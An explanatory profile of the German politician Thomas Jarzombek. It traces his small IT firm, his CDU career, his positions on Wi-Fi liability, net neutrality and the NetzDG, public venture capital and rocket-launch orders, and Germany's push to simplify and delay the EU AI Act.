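# Thomas Jarzombek: from a Düsseldorf IT business to Germany's digital ministry

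## His IT business, his rise in the Düsseldorf CDU and his first years in the Bundestag

Thomas Jarzombek, born in Düsseldorf on 28 April 1973, is a politician in the Christian Democratic Union (CDU), Chancellor Friedrich Merz's party. He has sat in the Bundestag, Germany's federal parliament, since 2009. Since 6 May 2025 he has also been a Parliamentary State Secretary at the Federal Ministry for Digital Transformation and Government Modernisation (BMDS). Germany created the ministry that month, with Karsten Wildberger as minister.

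His views on AI matter mainly because of that post. The ministry works on the AI Act, the EU law that sets duties for AI systems according to risk, and Jarzombek is one of two members of parliament who can stand in for Wildberger in the Bundestag and at government meetings. He already knew the field from his own small IT firm and most of a decade in digital and start-up policy.

| Years | Office |
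|---|---|
| 1999–2005 | Member of the Düsseldorf city council |
| 2005–2009 | Member of the state parliament of North Rhine-Westphalia; media policy spokesman of its CDU group |
| Since 2009 | Directly elected member of the Bundestag |
| Since 2014 | Chair of the CDU in Düsseldorf |
| 2014–2018 | Digital policy spokesman of the CDU/CSU group |
| 2017–2021 | Federal Government Coordinator for Aerospace |
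| 2018–2021 | Commissioner for the Digital Economy and Start-ups at the economics ministry |
| 2021–2025 | Education and research spokesman of the CDU/CSU group |
| Since 6 May 2025 | Parliamentary State Secretary at the digital ministry |

Most of these dates come from the ministry's CV, BMDS's *Thomas Jarzombek*. Two may be too early. AHK Griechenland's *Thomas Jarzombek*, a CV from his years at the economics ministry, dates the aerospace post from 11 April 2018 and the start-up post from 31 July 2019. Quadriga Hochschule, a Berlin university, dates the digital policy post from 2014, while WeAreDevelopers, a conference organiser, dates it from 2013 in *Thomas Jarzombek*.

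A directly elected member won the most votes in a constituency instead of entering parliament from a party list. A group spokesperson speaks for a parliamentary group on one policy field. The CDU/CSU group is the joint group of the CDU and its Bavarian sister party, the Christian Social Union. A ministry commissioner is the government's contact person for one industry and brings that industry's concerns to the ministry. A Parliamentary State Secretary is a member of the Bundestag who assists a minister and can represent the minister in parliament and cabinet. According to BMDS's *Parliamentary State Secretaries*, they can represent the minister only in areas the minister has delegated.

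### A firm that was "not a start-up"

Jarzombek began studying economics at Heinrich Heine University in Düsseldorf in 1993 and worked on the side as a freelance system administrator. In 1996 the job turned into an IT services company. Years later, in *Start-up-Spirit für Luft- und Raumfahrt*, an interview for WISTA, the company that runs the Adlershof technology park in Berlin, he was asked whether seed funding and founders' centres had existed in his day. He answered that his company was "not a start-up" and called it local *Mittelstand*, the German term for small and medium-sized business. He said that his side job had become full-time, and that the company had eventually grown to five people and covered all its costs from its own income.

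Jarzombek thinks start-ups and small and medium-sized firms need different kinds of policy. He said in the same interview that start-ups use risk capital to grow fast in new technology markets, and that their purpose is to become large companies that can compete internationally.

In 2000 he was also involved in a start-up project for shopping by mobile phone. The team had already programmed the software when it had to give up for lack of funding. He said that similar ideas later did very well and that he had learned from the failure. He gave this account some twenty years later, after he had made [public venture capital](#) his subject as a politician, and it perhaps fits that subject a little too neatly. The idea may simply have been too early, since phones in 2000 had tiny screens and slow connections.

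Sources differ on how long he ran the IT firm. According to the end note to the WISTA interview, he ran it until his election in 2009. According to his Bundestag biography, he stayed on as managing partner until 2013 and kept a share until the end of 2017. The biography is official and more detailed, so it is probably right, although the Bundestag relies on what members report about themselves. If so, he managed a company throughout his first term in parliament and still owned part of an IT business for most of his time as digital policy spokesman, though it is hard to see what a local firm of five people would have gained from the laws he dealt with then.

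Biographies also differ slightly on his studies. Some describe him as a dropout, while the two official ones list an intermediate exam (*Vordiplom*) in 1996. Both can be true, because the exam marked the halfway point of the old German degree and neither official biography lists a final exam.

### From the youth wing to a safe seat

Jarzombek was already well into a party career when he founded the company. He joined the CDU in 1990, before he turned eighteen, and chaired the Düsseldorf branch of its youth organisation, the Junge Union, from 1994 to 2001. From 2000 to 2006 he was deputy chair of the Junge Union in North Rhine-Westphalia, Germany's most populous state. He entered the city council in 1999 and left it in 2005 for the state parliament, where he was the CDU group's spokesman on media policy and for its younger members. He joined the state party's executive in 2007 and became leader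 of the Düsseldorf CDU in 2014.

Jarzombek took on national party posts late. He has sat on the executive of the Mittelstands- und Wirtschaftsunion, the CDU/CSU's association for small and medium-sized business, since 2021, and leads its commission on digital affairs. In December 2021 he ran for its chair and lost to Gitta Connemann. He joined the CDU's national executive in 2022.

His constituency, Düsseldorf I, covers the north of the city. The CDU has held it for all but two terms since 1949, so winning the party's nomination was a large part of winning the seat. In 2009 he won 43.5% of the vote and beat Michael Müller, the Social Democrat who had held the seat from 1998 to 2005. His share rose to 47.9% in 2013, fell to 40.4% in 2017 and 31.1% in 2021, then recovered to 36.1% in 2025. A Social Democrat came second every time. The only race that was at all close was in 2021, when his margin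 shrank to 8.7 points.

Voters have two votes, one for a constituency candidate and one for a party list. Jarzombek has always done better than his party's list, by about ten points in 2009 and six in 2025. Some of this lead may be a personal following, but supporters of the Free Democrats (FDP), a small pro-business party, also often give their candidate vote to the CDU. In 2009 the FDP list took 20.0% in Düsseldorf I and the FDP candidate 10.4%, a gap nearly as large as Jarzombek's lead over the CDU list.

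### Spokesman for digital policy

When Jarzombek took over digital policy for the CDU/CSU group, Angela Merkel was governing in coalition with the Social Democrats (SPD). Much of the argument over internet law therefore took place within the government, and sometimes within his own group.

Open Wi-Fi is an example of this. A café or hotel with a free hotspot was liable if a guest used it to download a film illegally, and as Fortune (2016) explained, the fear of being sued kept such hotspots rare in Germany. In a letter of April 2015, the CDU/CSU-Bundestagsfraktion (2015) said it wanted more Wi-Fi, but argued that owning a connection brought responsibility, so only operators who took proper care of their access should be freed from liability. The objection is that café owners can't easily know in advance how much care a court will find sufficient, so they still have reason to fear being sued.

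In May 2016, taz reported, the digital policy spokesmen of the CDU and the SPD announced the end of the liability. Jarzombek was the CDU spokesman, so he was on the liberal side of the question by then, though the announcement gives little indication of his reasons. A year later, the SPD negotiators Held, Flisek and Klingbeil (2017) complained in *Durchbruch beim WLAN-Gesetz* that the CDU/CSU group had only just stopped resisting the bill that would settle the question. They were writing three months before an election and had a strong motive to blame their coalition partner, but the dates support their complaint. The law that abolished most of the liability took effect on 13 October 2017, according to *Internetnutzung durch Gäste* (2018), the German tourism association DTV's guidance for its members.

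Jarzombek has himself commented on net neutrality, the principle that network operators treat all data alike, whoever sends it and whatever it contains. In June 2015 EU negotiators were close to agreeing on a regulation, but still had to decide how to treat "specialised services", which operators would carry with guaranteed quality alongside the ordinary internet. The ordinary internet works on "best effort", delivering data as well as it can at any given moment, without guaranteed quality.

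Jarzombek was the first politician to speak at a committee hearing on 17 June, recorded in the Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 41. Sitzung* (2015). He said the German government's position was that the best-effort internet must not get worse and that all services within one class must be treated equally. He liked the idea of concentrating on new services that can't tolerate delay, such as those for connected cars, and asked how a regulator would have to police such a class so that the "monopolists from Silicon Valley" did not gain an advantage. He also said a broadband entrepreneur had told his group that rural networks cost too much for what they earned, and that the net neutrality debate was therefore also about how to raise mobile operators' revenue. Jarzombek asked whether, if so, there was another way to raise that revenue without weakening net neutrality.

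Thomas Lohninger, who spoke for the umbrella group European Digital Rights, was unhappy with the government's position and asked who would define the classes. He proposed a technical test instead, under which an operator could offer a specialised service only where best effort could not do the job. Ben Scott, an American policy expert who headed a Berlin think tank, argued against paid priority on economic grounds. When more data reaches a router than it can pass on, paid priority moves some of it to the front of the queue, and some of the rest waits too long and is lost. An operator can sell priority only while there is a queue, so it has less reason to eliminate it. Scott added that the richest buyers would be the Silicon Valley giants and that young companies in Berlin would suffer most. Jarzombek's question about monopolists referred to this last point, which Scott had made in his opening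 statement.

By contrast, Bernhard Rohleder, head of the industry association Bitkom, saw no need for any rule. He called the problem a phantom and asked why a gamer willing to pay ten euros a month for a connection with almost no delay should be forbidden to do so. His answer to Jarzombek's question about revenue did not depend on selling priority. He said operators needed stable rules, and public support where a rural line would never pay for itself. A spectrum auction then under way had already raised more than four billion euros, and the proceeds were going into digital infrastructure.

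The EU regulation that followed still allowed specialised services, but within strict limits. Digitale Gesellschaft (2016), a digital rights group that had also sent an expert to the hearing, interpreted it as giving users a right to reach any content or service over their internet access, and as allowing a specialised service only where its special treatment is necessary. This is close to Lohninger's test. It would also allow the connected cars Jarzombek had in mind, if they need special treatment.

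Two years later he had sharper doubts about a bill from his own coalition. The CDU/CSU and SPD groups introduced the network enforcement law (*Netzwerkdurchsetzungsgesetz*, or NetzDG) in the Bundestag on 16 May 2017 as the *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Verbesserung der Rechtsdurchsetzung in sozialen Netzwerken* (2017). It targeted hate crime and other criminal content on social networks. Once a user complained, a large network would have 24 hours to remove or block an "obviously unlawful" post and seven days for other unlawful posts. Fines could reach 50 million euros.

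At the hearing on 19 June, according to the Bundestag's *Protokoll der 153. Sitzung* (2017), Jarzombek raised the danger of overblocking, where platforms that face fines for leaving a post up may delete lawful posts to be safe. He asked where the bill let people object when a platform deleted their posts. He also asked about start-ups, since the duties would apply from two million registered users and a young company might reach that number very suddenly. Later he returned to the 24-hour rule. One of the experts, the law professor Rolf Schwartmann, had suggested a panel of five, with a post counting as obviously unlawful only if all five agreed. Jarzombek asked whether the bill already allowed for such a procedure, or whether networks could agree on model guidelines with the Federal Office of Justice, as in youth protection. He said he had "great doubts" that everyone involved would really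 know what was obviously unlawful, and he feared that the draft handled this very poorly.

Wolfgang Schulz, a media law scholar, agreed that a right of objection was decisive. Rohleder, a lobbyist, replied to the point about start-ups by predicting that companies with such business models would stop operating in Germany and serve German users from abroad. He gave figures for how fast a dating site can grow, but named no company that planned to leave.

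The case for the law was serious. Justice Minister Heiko Maas told the Bundestag, in a speech printed in the Bundesregierung's *Bulletin Nr. 80-1* (2017), that the government had spent 14 months on talks and that the big platforms did not meet their obligations without political pressure. DW reported that he answered concerns about overblocking by saying that fines would punish only systematic failures, never a single wrong decision, and that in practice platforms deleted too little. The Green politician Renate Künast was not reassured and asked at the hearing how many mistakes a month would count as systematic when complaints numbered in the hundreds of thousands.

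Ulf Bornemann, a Hamburg prosecutor, reported that his city had opened 40 hate crime investigations in 2014 and 262 in 2016, and that a request abroad for a suspect's account data could take months. He said it would really help to require networks to name someone in Germany who accepts official requests. He did not expect the law to reduce the number of cases. His evidence therefore supports that duty much better than the deletion deadlines. The duty was hardly in dispute, since the alliance of associations and civil society groups whose appeal Bitkom (2017) published wanted to drop everything else in the bill.

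By 27 June the coalition had agreed on changes, including a self-regulation option that lets platforms leave difficult decisions to an outside body under state supervision. Jarzombek and several colleagues had asked about this option at the hearing, and most of the legal experts favoured it, so he shares the credit. The alliance welcomed the option but still called on the coalition not to pass the bill. The Bundestag passed the amended bill on 30 June, as the FDP noted in a letter of protest to the European Commission.

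## Public money for start-ups and space companies, and the opposition years

In 2018 Jarzombek moved from digital policy to the economics ministry, then led by Peter Altmaier (CDU). He served there as the federal government's aerospace coordinator and the ministry's start-up commissioner.

The later starting dates for both posts are correct. Ddorf-Aktuell's *Thomas Jarzombek wird Beauftragter für Digitale Wirtschaft und Start-ups*, a local news item from the time, confirms that Altmaier made him start-up commissioner only at the end of July 2019. He left both posts when the government changed in December 2021, after less than two and a half years as start-up commissioner. The Green politician Anna Christmann took over aerospace on 5 January 2022, according to BMWK's *Federal government appoints commissioners and coordinators* (2022).

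In an answer published by the transparency platform FragDenStaat, the government justified the new post by the size of the digital economy, which had produced 108 billion euros of value in 2017. It described Jarzombek as a proven digital expert whom businesses could turn to. Another ministry official, Marco-Alexander Breit, had most of the responsibility for AI and was in charge of the ministry's AI staff, according to the industrial trade fair Hannover Messe.

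### Investor and customer

Jarzombek wanted the state to supply some of the venture capital that young technology companies need, and to buy from them early. When he took office, he promised to improve start-up financing and the state's role as a buyer of technology. In the WISTA interview, after he had left government, he said private investors should carry at least half the risk because then they check a project properly. When public money is too easy to get, he argued, some of it goes to ideas that turn out to have no market. He also thought the private share could replace the application procedures that often make public funding bureaucratic.

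This rule is sensible because officials have no special talent for guessing which of twenty software companies will survive, and they lose nothing of their own if they guess wrong. Investors do lose something of their own, so the state can follow their choice and pay the same price.

KfW Capital, a subsidiary of Germany's state-owned development bank KfW, works in roughly this way. It puts money into venture capital funds, which then choose the companies. It invests on the same terms as private investors and provides at most 19.9% of a fund (KfW, 2024). A newer programme called Scale-up Direct invests in individual companies and follows Jarzombek's rule almost exactly. According to the government in the Bundestag's *Start-up- und Skalierungsfinanzierung* (2026), private investors must supply at least half of every funding round, and KfW Capital buys and sells at the same time and on the same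 terms as the private fund investing alongside it. The rule is not only Jarzombek's idea, because the government uses these equal terms to comply with EU state aid law.

Investors who check carefully will choose the companies with the best prospects, which are also the ones that could most easily have found money elsewhere. The state then makes few bad investments but may not change much.

### From 4 billion euros to 60 billion

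Jarzombek told WISTA that Germany was putting about four billion euros into the market when he started, mostly through the European Investment Fund, the High-Tech Gründerfonds (a fund for very young companies) and EXIST, a programme for university spin-offs. He said "we" had multiplied this sum by five within four years, to 20 billion, by adding four billion for KfW Capital, two billion in pandemic aid and ten billion for the Future Fund (*Zukunftsfonds*), which finances start-ups in their expensive growth phase. Citing KfW, he said that an average of two private euros were invested for every public one, which adds 40 billion and brings the total to 60 billion.

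The addition is correct, but the 60 billion is a projection, as is some of the public money in it. The Future Fund's ten billion consists of a guarantee of up to 8.5 billion for KfW and permission to commit another 1.5 billion, as the Greens noted in a parliamentary question to the government. KfW invests on the government's behalf, has until the end of 2030 to commit the money, and can ask the government to cover losses.

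By the end of 2023, two years after Jarzombek left, the fund's programmes had committed about 3.3 billion euros. That is the sum of the amounts in the Bundestag's *Ausbau des Zukunftsfonds für Deutschland* (2024), a government reply to a question from his own parliamentary group. The total includes money from partners, so the Future Fund itself had committed less than a third of its ten billion. This is a reasonable pace for a fund that started in 2021 and runs until 2030. But most of these commitments are promises to venture capital funds, which collect the money over several years as they find companies to invest in, so start-ups had probably received much less.

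Two of his items may also overlap, because KfW Capital has run parts of the Future Fund since 2021. By March 2025, KfW Capital had invested more than 2.5 billion euros in 132 funds, according to KfW's *2024* (2025), and some of that money presumably came from the Future Fund.

Jarzombek also can't take personal credit for all of it. KfW Capital already existed when he became start-up commissioner. It dates from 2018, as the government noted in the Bundestag's *Bericht über die Inanspruchnahme der Fördermittel aus dem ERP-Sondervermögen im Jahr 2024* (2025). The government and the Bundestag also have to grant any money a commissioner pushes for, so his "we" is fair if it means the whole coalition.

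The two-to-one ratio is the weakest part of the calculation. It measures how much private money was invested alongside public money, which the programmes' rules largely determine. KfW Capital, for example, reports that the funds it backs invest about four times its contribution in German companies. But KfW Capital provides at most 19.9% of a fund, so each fund is at least five times the size of that contribution, whether or not the public money attracted any private investors. Jarzombek's own rule guarantees only one private euro for each public euro, which would give a total of 40 billion.

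These ratios don't show what private investors would have done without KfW. Finding out would require comparing the funds KfW Capital backed with similar funds it turned down.

By 2024 his own parliamentary group was asking why the government expected the Future Fund's last 1.75 billion euros to attract only the same amount of private money. According to the Bundestag's record, the government denied expecting so little but said it could quantify the private investment only afterwards. It also said the fund had not yet been evaluated, though KfW's researchers were preparing a first status report. It knew of no company in the fund's portfolio that had closed, become insolvent or left Germany by the end of 2023. That is mildly encouraging, but the oldest investments were then less than three years old.

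Germany's federal auditors, the Bundesrechnungshof, objected in *Information über die Entwicklung des Einzelplans 09* (2025) that the government pays KfW's running costs for the fund from a budget line meant for losses under guarantees. The fund's administration cost 19.1 million euros in 2023. This complaint about bookkeeping is reasonable, but it has no bearing on whether the fund helps start-ups.

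Jarzombek thought the market confirmed his figures, citing a finding by the consultancy EY that the venture capital available in Germany tripled between 2020 and 2021. However, the Future Fund's programmes only started in 2021, too late to explain much of the increase. Investors in the United States and elsewhere also spent record sums on start-ups that year, when interest rates were very low. A slump followed just as the Future Fund was making its first big commitments, so public money can hardly have been the main influence on the market. *Der deutsche Venture Capital-Markt nach dem ‚Boom and Bust‘* (Metzger and Viete, 2025), by two KfW economists, describes the German market as much more mature after the slump than a decade earlier, though start-ups in important foreign markets still had more capital available.

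*KfW Venture Capital-Dashboard Q4 2024*, by the same economists, Viete and Metzger, puts investment in German start-ups in 2024 at about 7.4 billion euros, 4% more than the year before. At 7.4 billion a year, investment across the whole market, with and without public money, would take about eight years to add up to 60 billion.

There is better evidence for the more modest claim that the many public programmes have made early-stage funding in Germany good. The government reached this conclusion in its 2025 report, printed by the Bundestag, although it was judging its own work. Companies in the growth phase still often lacked capital, especially from European investors.

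The Future Fund is meant to fill this gap, and one part of it, the Growth Fund Germany, has had some success. It won over important institutional investors and reached its target of one billion euros in autumn 2023, according to a government progress report printed by the Bundestag. A year later it had committed 567 million euros to 29 venture capital funds. KfW said in *A year after the final closing* (2024) that lower company valuations were helping it build its portfolio. A public investor that keeps investing in a slump gets better prices and may save good companies from running out of money. This is perhaps a stronger argument for Jarzombek's policy than the boom of 2021.

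### Two rocket launches for 11 million euros

In his aerospace post, Jarzombek could test the idea of the state as a customer for space companies. Germany held a competition for microlaunchers, small rockets that carry small satellites into orbit. He told WISTA that three winning teams would each get half a million euros to develop their technology and then receive government orders. Isar Aerospace, a German company that won the first round, got an 11-million-euro order for two launches.

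When the state places an order, it gets a satellite into orbit for its money, and private investors can see that the company has a paying customer. Isar had raised 155 million euros of venture capital by the time of the interview, and Jarzombek joked that it surely hadn't hurt that the state was "threatening" to place orders. The order was worth only about 7% of the venture capital, so if it helped, it did so mainly as a signal to investors. It is hard to know how many of them needed that signal, just as it is hard to know what KfW's money achieved.

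The state was also ordering flights on a rocket that had never flown. The rocket, Isar's Spectrum, first lifted off from Andøya in Norway on 30 March 2025 (Wall, 2026, *Watch German company Isar Aerospace attempt historic launch from Norway today*), more than three years after Jarzombek had left office. The flight lasted 30 seconds (European Space Agency, 2026, *Spectrum’s qualifying second launch*). In June 2026 Isar was still trying to launch a second Spectrum.

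Isar Aerospace's Spectrum rocket reached orbit on its second flight, on 5 September 2026 (ESA, *Isar Aerospace achieves first launch to orbit from continental Europe*, 2026). It released five CubeSats (Parsonson, *Isar Aerospace Completes First Successful Spectrum Flight*, 2026). Jarzombek once compared the size of these satellites to a wine carton. Spectrum was the first commercial European rocket to reach orbit from continental Europe (Stanciuc, *Isar Aerospace reaches orbit on its second flight*, 2026).

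The competition picked a company that could build a working rocket. But ESA had also supported Isar through its Boost! programme, so the rocket can't be credited to the German order alone. ESA classed the September launch as a qualification flight, and it is uncertain whether it counts as one of the two launches Germany ordered.

Jarzombek wanted to use the model more widely. He told WISTA that the government had started a similar competition for quantum computing and had prepared one for small satellites for the next government. He also said that small and medium-sized firms had tripled their share of ESA contracts after the agency's 2019 ministerial council, where Germany had pushed for this. He complained that the same handful of corporations got all the orders, and argued that governments should trust small companies because some of them grow large, as SpaceX did.

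Jarzombek thought money and orders were not enough where regulation held companies back. He was fairly content with the rules for spaceflight, under which the state takes over liability if a company fails, but not with those for drones. He accepted that the state had to protect people as the sky became more crowded, and compared the technical checks this requires to Germany's compulsory car inspections. But the rules did not allow drones to fly out of the operator's sight to a destination not specified beforehand. A drone carrying a defibrillator has to do this, since nobody knows where the next emergency will be. The example is well chosen, though the same rule may still be right for drones that deliver parcels.

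### In opposition

In the same month that he lost his government posts, Jarzombek also lost the contest to succeed Carsten Linnemann as chair of the Mittelstands- und Wirtschaftsunion. The winner was Gitta Connemann, another CDU member of the Bundestag. Jarzombek was perhaps an unusual candidate for an association of small and medium-sized businesses, because he had spent the previous years on start-ups.

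In opposition, Jarzombek worked mainly on education and research, as the CDU/CSU group's spokesman. BMDS also lists him as deputy head of an expert commission on educational advancement. In 2022 he led the CDU's negotiators on education when the party formed a coalition with the Greens in North Rhine-Westphalia.

He continued to work on his old subjects. In the WISTA interview he said that the 100 billion euros Germany had set aside to modernise its armed forces should benefit young companies too. His group also monitored the Future Fund. In its 2024 question it asked about a programme for venture capital funds with enough women or non-binary people in senior positions, and whether the economics ministry would accept lower returns from them. According to the Bundestag's record, the government replied that these funds had to pass the same financial checks as any other. The question came from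 the whole group, so it is weak evidence of Jarzombek's own opinion, but it fits his view that public money should follow commercial judgement.

He also sat on the Bundestag's Committee on Digital Affairs in these years, while the EU negotiated and adopted the AI Act.

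## At the digital ministry: simplifying and delaying the AI Act

Merz's government created the digital ministry on 6 May 2025, the day it took office, and Jarzombek became one of the ministry's two Parliamentary State Secretaries the same day. The ministry took over digital policy, which several ministries had previously shared, and is also responsible for modernising the state. Wildberger, the minister, previously ran the company behind the electronics chains MediaMarkt and Saturn. He negotiates with other EU governments and presents the ministry's bills to the Bundestag. The other Parliamentary State Secretary is Philipp Amthor, a lawyer and also a CDU member.

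Amthor and Jarzombek seem to divide their work along the lines of the ministry's name. Amthor speaks mostly on administrative reform and cutting red tape, and Jarzombek on digital subjects such as AI and data centres. Jarzombek also signed the government's statement on the AI Act in April 2026. But the minister sets policy, so it is hard to tell how much of the ministry's position on AI is Jarzombek's own.

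### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024 and regulates AI mainly by what people use it for. It bans a few uses, such as building a face recognition database by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet.

The strictest duties apply to high-risk systems. Some systems are high-risk because they help to make decisions in areas listed in Annex III of the law, which include hiring, education, credit, policing, migration and the courts. Others are high-risk because they are a safety part of a product that already needs a safety check, such as a lift or a medical device. The developer of a high-risk system must control its risks, check the training data, document how the system works and make sure that people can oversee it. Before selling the system, the developer must also complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the law.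 An organisation that only uses the system, which the law calls a deployer, has fewer duties.

Developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, must document their models and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks. The Act also sets transparency duties, such as labelling AI-generated images.

These duties start on different dates, and the AI omnibus, a package of amendments that the EU agreed in May 2026, moved some of them. The new dates below come from *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, a summary by the law firm White & Case.

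| Part of the law | Original start | After the AI omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Banned uses | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged, but with new bans |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Transparency | 2 August 2026 | Mostly unchanged; generators already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to mark their output |
| High-risk systems listed by use | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems built into products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

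The main argument for the delay was that the technical standards were late. The law requires, for instance, that a high-risk system be accurate enough for its purpose, and standards are supposed to specify which tests a company can use to prove this. A month after taking office, Wildberger told a meeting of EU ministers in Luxembourg that Germany was open to longer deadlines because of the missing standards, according to heise online's *AI Regulation*. The Czech Republic wanted to postpone some parts by two years. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology, warned that merely discussing a delay would make companies less willing to apply the rules, but she did not rule one out.

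Her warning is fair. Companies that expect a postponement have good reason to stop preparing, and those that prepared on time have spent the money early. But it is hard to see how anyone could have proved compliance using standards that did not exist.

The Commission proposed the omnibus on 19 November 2025, with support from Germany and France. Newswav's *France, Germany support simplification push for digital rules* reported that it was supposed to save billions of euros, while left-leaning members of the European Parliament and civil society groups feared that it would dismantle protections.

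### The statement Jarzombek signed

A month later, on 19 December, the Bundesrat, the chamber of Germany's federal states, passed a resolution calling for a review of the EU's AI rules. The federal government replied on 21 April 2026 (Bundesregierung, 2026). Jarzombek's own part is a one-sentence cover letter sending the reply on the government's behalf, so the reply is the position of a coalition that includes the Social Democrats.

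It promises "real simplifications" that would make companies more competitive without reducing the AI Act's level of protection. Most of its demands concern the scope of the law.

One is that simple statistical models, such as linear or logistic regression, should not count as AI. Linear regression predicts a number by adding up a few factors, each multiplied by a fixed weight. Logistic regression turns such a sum, z, into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A bank might compute z from an applicant's income, debts and missed payments to estimate the chance of default. Statisticians used these methods long before AI regulation, and a bank can see exactly how much each factor counted. The government wants the Commission to say clearly, in its guidelines on what an AI system is, that the law does not cover these methods.

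This is reasonable insofar as the law is meant to deal with systems nobody can see into. But a regression fitted to unfair past decisions will repeat them. Credit scoring is on the high-risk list because a wrong score can harm people, for example by denying them a loan, and that harm has little to do with how complicated the formula is.

The government also wanted to clarify some of the high-risk uses in Annex III and delete others, though it did not name any. It referred to the law's procedure for deletions, which allows the Commission to remove a use only if it no longer poses a significant risk and removing it does not lower the overall level of protection. For deletions, this procedure enforces the promise to keep protection intact.

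In its reply, the government asked for an end to double regulation of industry. If a product already goes through a safety check under the law for its sector, the government wanted its AI to be checked in the same procedure. It argued that this would also prevent bottlenecks at the notified bodies, the independent organisations that carry out such checks. It also wanted the AI Act to fit better with other EU laws, including those on data protection and cybersecurity, and to define terms such as "provider" more clearly.

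The AI Office, a unit of the Commission, supervises general-purpose models, and the omnibus was going to give it more power over systems built on them. Germany wanted exceptions so that national supervisors would remain responsible for security authorities such as the police. That would change who supervises these authorities, but would not by itself release them from any duty.

Jarzombek has been much more general when speaking for himself. In September 2026 he warned that Europe concentrates too much on regulation and is falling behind the United States and China, according to *Staatssekretär*, a report by the news agency dpa in the Ostfriesen-Zeitung. He has also said that the AI Act drew no AI developers to Europe. He clearly agrees with the direction of the statement, but these remarks don't show whether he would have chosen each of its demands, such as the one about regression.

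Wildberger (2026) made the fullest version of the government's case in *Rede des Bundesministers für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung*, a speech to the Bundestag on 20 March. He described a founder from Munich whose AI made production up to 20% more efficient, but whose first customer was in the United States because the legal framework there was faster and simpler. He argued that if Europe regulates away every risk in advance, others will set the standards and Europe will have no chance to build its own values into the technology. He also called safety Germany's "moat", meaning that trustworthy AI would be a competitive advantage in fields such as health care.

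The founder's case is a weak example because the duties for high-risk systems did not yet apply in March 2026, and software that only makes a factory more efficient may never fall under them. Uncertainty about the AI Act may still have put customers off, but slow purchasing departments could also explain their hesitation.

### More time, and a separate path for machinery

Negotiators for the Parliament, the Commission and the member states agreed on the omnibus overnight into 7 May 2026, just over two weeks after Jarzombek's letter. The Parliament approved it on 16 June. The member states followed on 29 June, according to the law firm Garrigues. The omnibus appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July as the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) and took effect on 27 July, six days before the original high-risk deadline.

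Germany got much of what it had asked for. The high-risk duties start 16 months later for systems listed by use and 12 months later for those built into products. Machinery, one of Germany's most important industries, no longer falls under the full set of high-risk rules. The Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung* (2026) explains that the Commission must instead add AI requirements to the EU's machinery law by 2 August 2028. Those requirements haven't been written yet, so nobody can say whether they will protect factory workers as well as the original rules would have.

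The omnibus also clarifies that AI that only assists users or improves performance is not automatically a "safety component" if its failure would endanger nobody. This is probably the best example of a duty that the EU could cut without lowering protection, and it would help the founder from Munich.

Under the omnibus, companies no longer have to ensure that their staff understand AI well enough, but they must still take measures to support this. The omnibus also bans AI systems for making child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and it strengthens the AI Office.

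Bitkom's *EU Trilogverhandlungen AI Act* (2026) called the deal a good signal for industrial AI because companies would avoid duplicate tests and paperwork, but said it fell short of what was possible and necessary, removing double regulation in only some of the areas where this is needed. Before the deal, Siemens head Roland Busch had threatened to redirect planned AI investments if the AI Act stayed as it was, according to the left-wing daily junge Welt, and Gunther Kegel of the electrical industry association ZVEI had called additional laws for industrial AI superfluous for now.

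The same article cites a survey in which 65% of industrial companies in Germany said they already used AI in production, compared with 61% in the EU and 56% worldwide. So the prospect of the AI Act has not kept German factories from adopting AI. This doesn't refute Busch, who was talking about where Siemens would invest in future, but it makes his threat look less representative of the whole industry.

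White & Case supports part of industry's complaint, saying that the extra time "does not materially reduce the work required". For example, a company that has to document a hiring system will still have to do so, but later.

Critics object to the delay itself. Koever (2026), in *EU-Parlament und Rat einigen sich auf gelockerte Pflichten für die Industrie*, published on the digital rights site netzpolitik.org, described the deal as softening the law, with weaker duties for industry and a considerable delay. Die Linke, Germany's Left party, asked the government to oppose any postponement or dilution of AI rules. The European Parliament maintains in *AI Act* (2026), a press release on the vote, that the law's main provisions and its risk-based approach remain.

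The claim that protection does not fall is true of the law as it will eventually apply, because the final duties are mostly the same. But during the 16 months until then, protection will be lower because people assessed by high-risk systems will have to do without those duties. Someone unfairly rejected by hiring software in early 2027 can still turn to discrimination and data protection law, but the developer won't have had to meet the AI Act's requirements first.

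### One impact assessment or two

The government's claim is easiest to test on its demand to drop the fundamental rights impact assessment. Germany had already made this demand in an October 2025 position paper. In the statement Jarzombek signed, the government says that the impact assessment under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, is enough, and that the European Parliament took essentially the same position in the negotiations.

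The two assessments overlap a good deal. Under the GDPR, an organisation must assess any processing of personal data that is likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk. It has to describe the processing, explain why it is necessary, and set out the risks and how it will address them. These rights and freedoms include more than privacy, so a bank that examines its credit scoring properly should already ask whether the system discriminates.

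Far fewer organisations have to carry out the AI Act's assessment. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 27*, the duty covers public bodies and private providers of public services that use a high-risk system from Annex III, except in critical infrastructure. It also covers anyone who uses AI to score credit or to assess risks and set prices for life and health insurance. Before first using the system, they must write down how they will use it, which groups it is likely to affect, what harm it could do them, how people will oversee it, and what happens if something goes wrong. They must then notify the supervisor of the results, a requirement also listed in a comparison by the compliance vendor cyberwerksuite.

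Dropping the assessment would thus do very little for the industrial companies the government wants to help. A car maker that sorts job applications with AI doesn't normally have to carry it out. Dropping it would mainly benefit public authorities, banks and insurers.

It also would not save these organisations from doing everything twice, because the AI Act already deals with the overlap. Under the 2024 text of Article 27, which the data protection firm DATUREX reproduces, the fundamental rights assessment complements the data protection assessment where the latter already meets one of the obligations. A bank, for example, can reuse its existing data protection assessment, so deleting one of the two saves less work the more they overlap.

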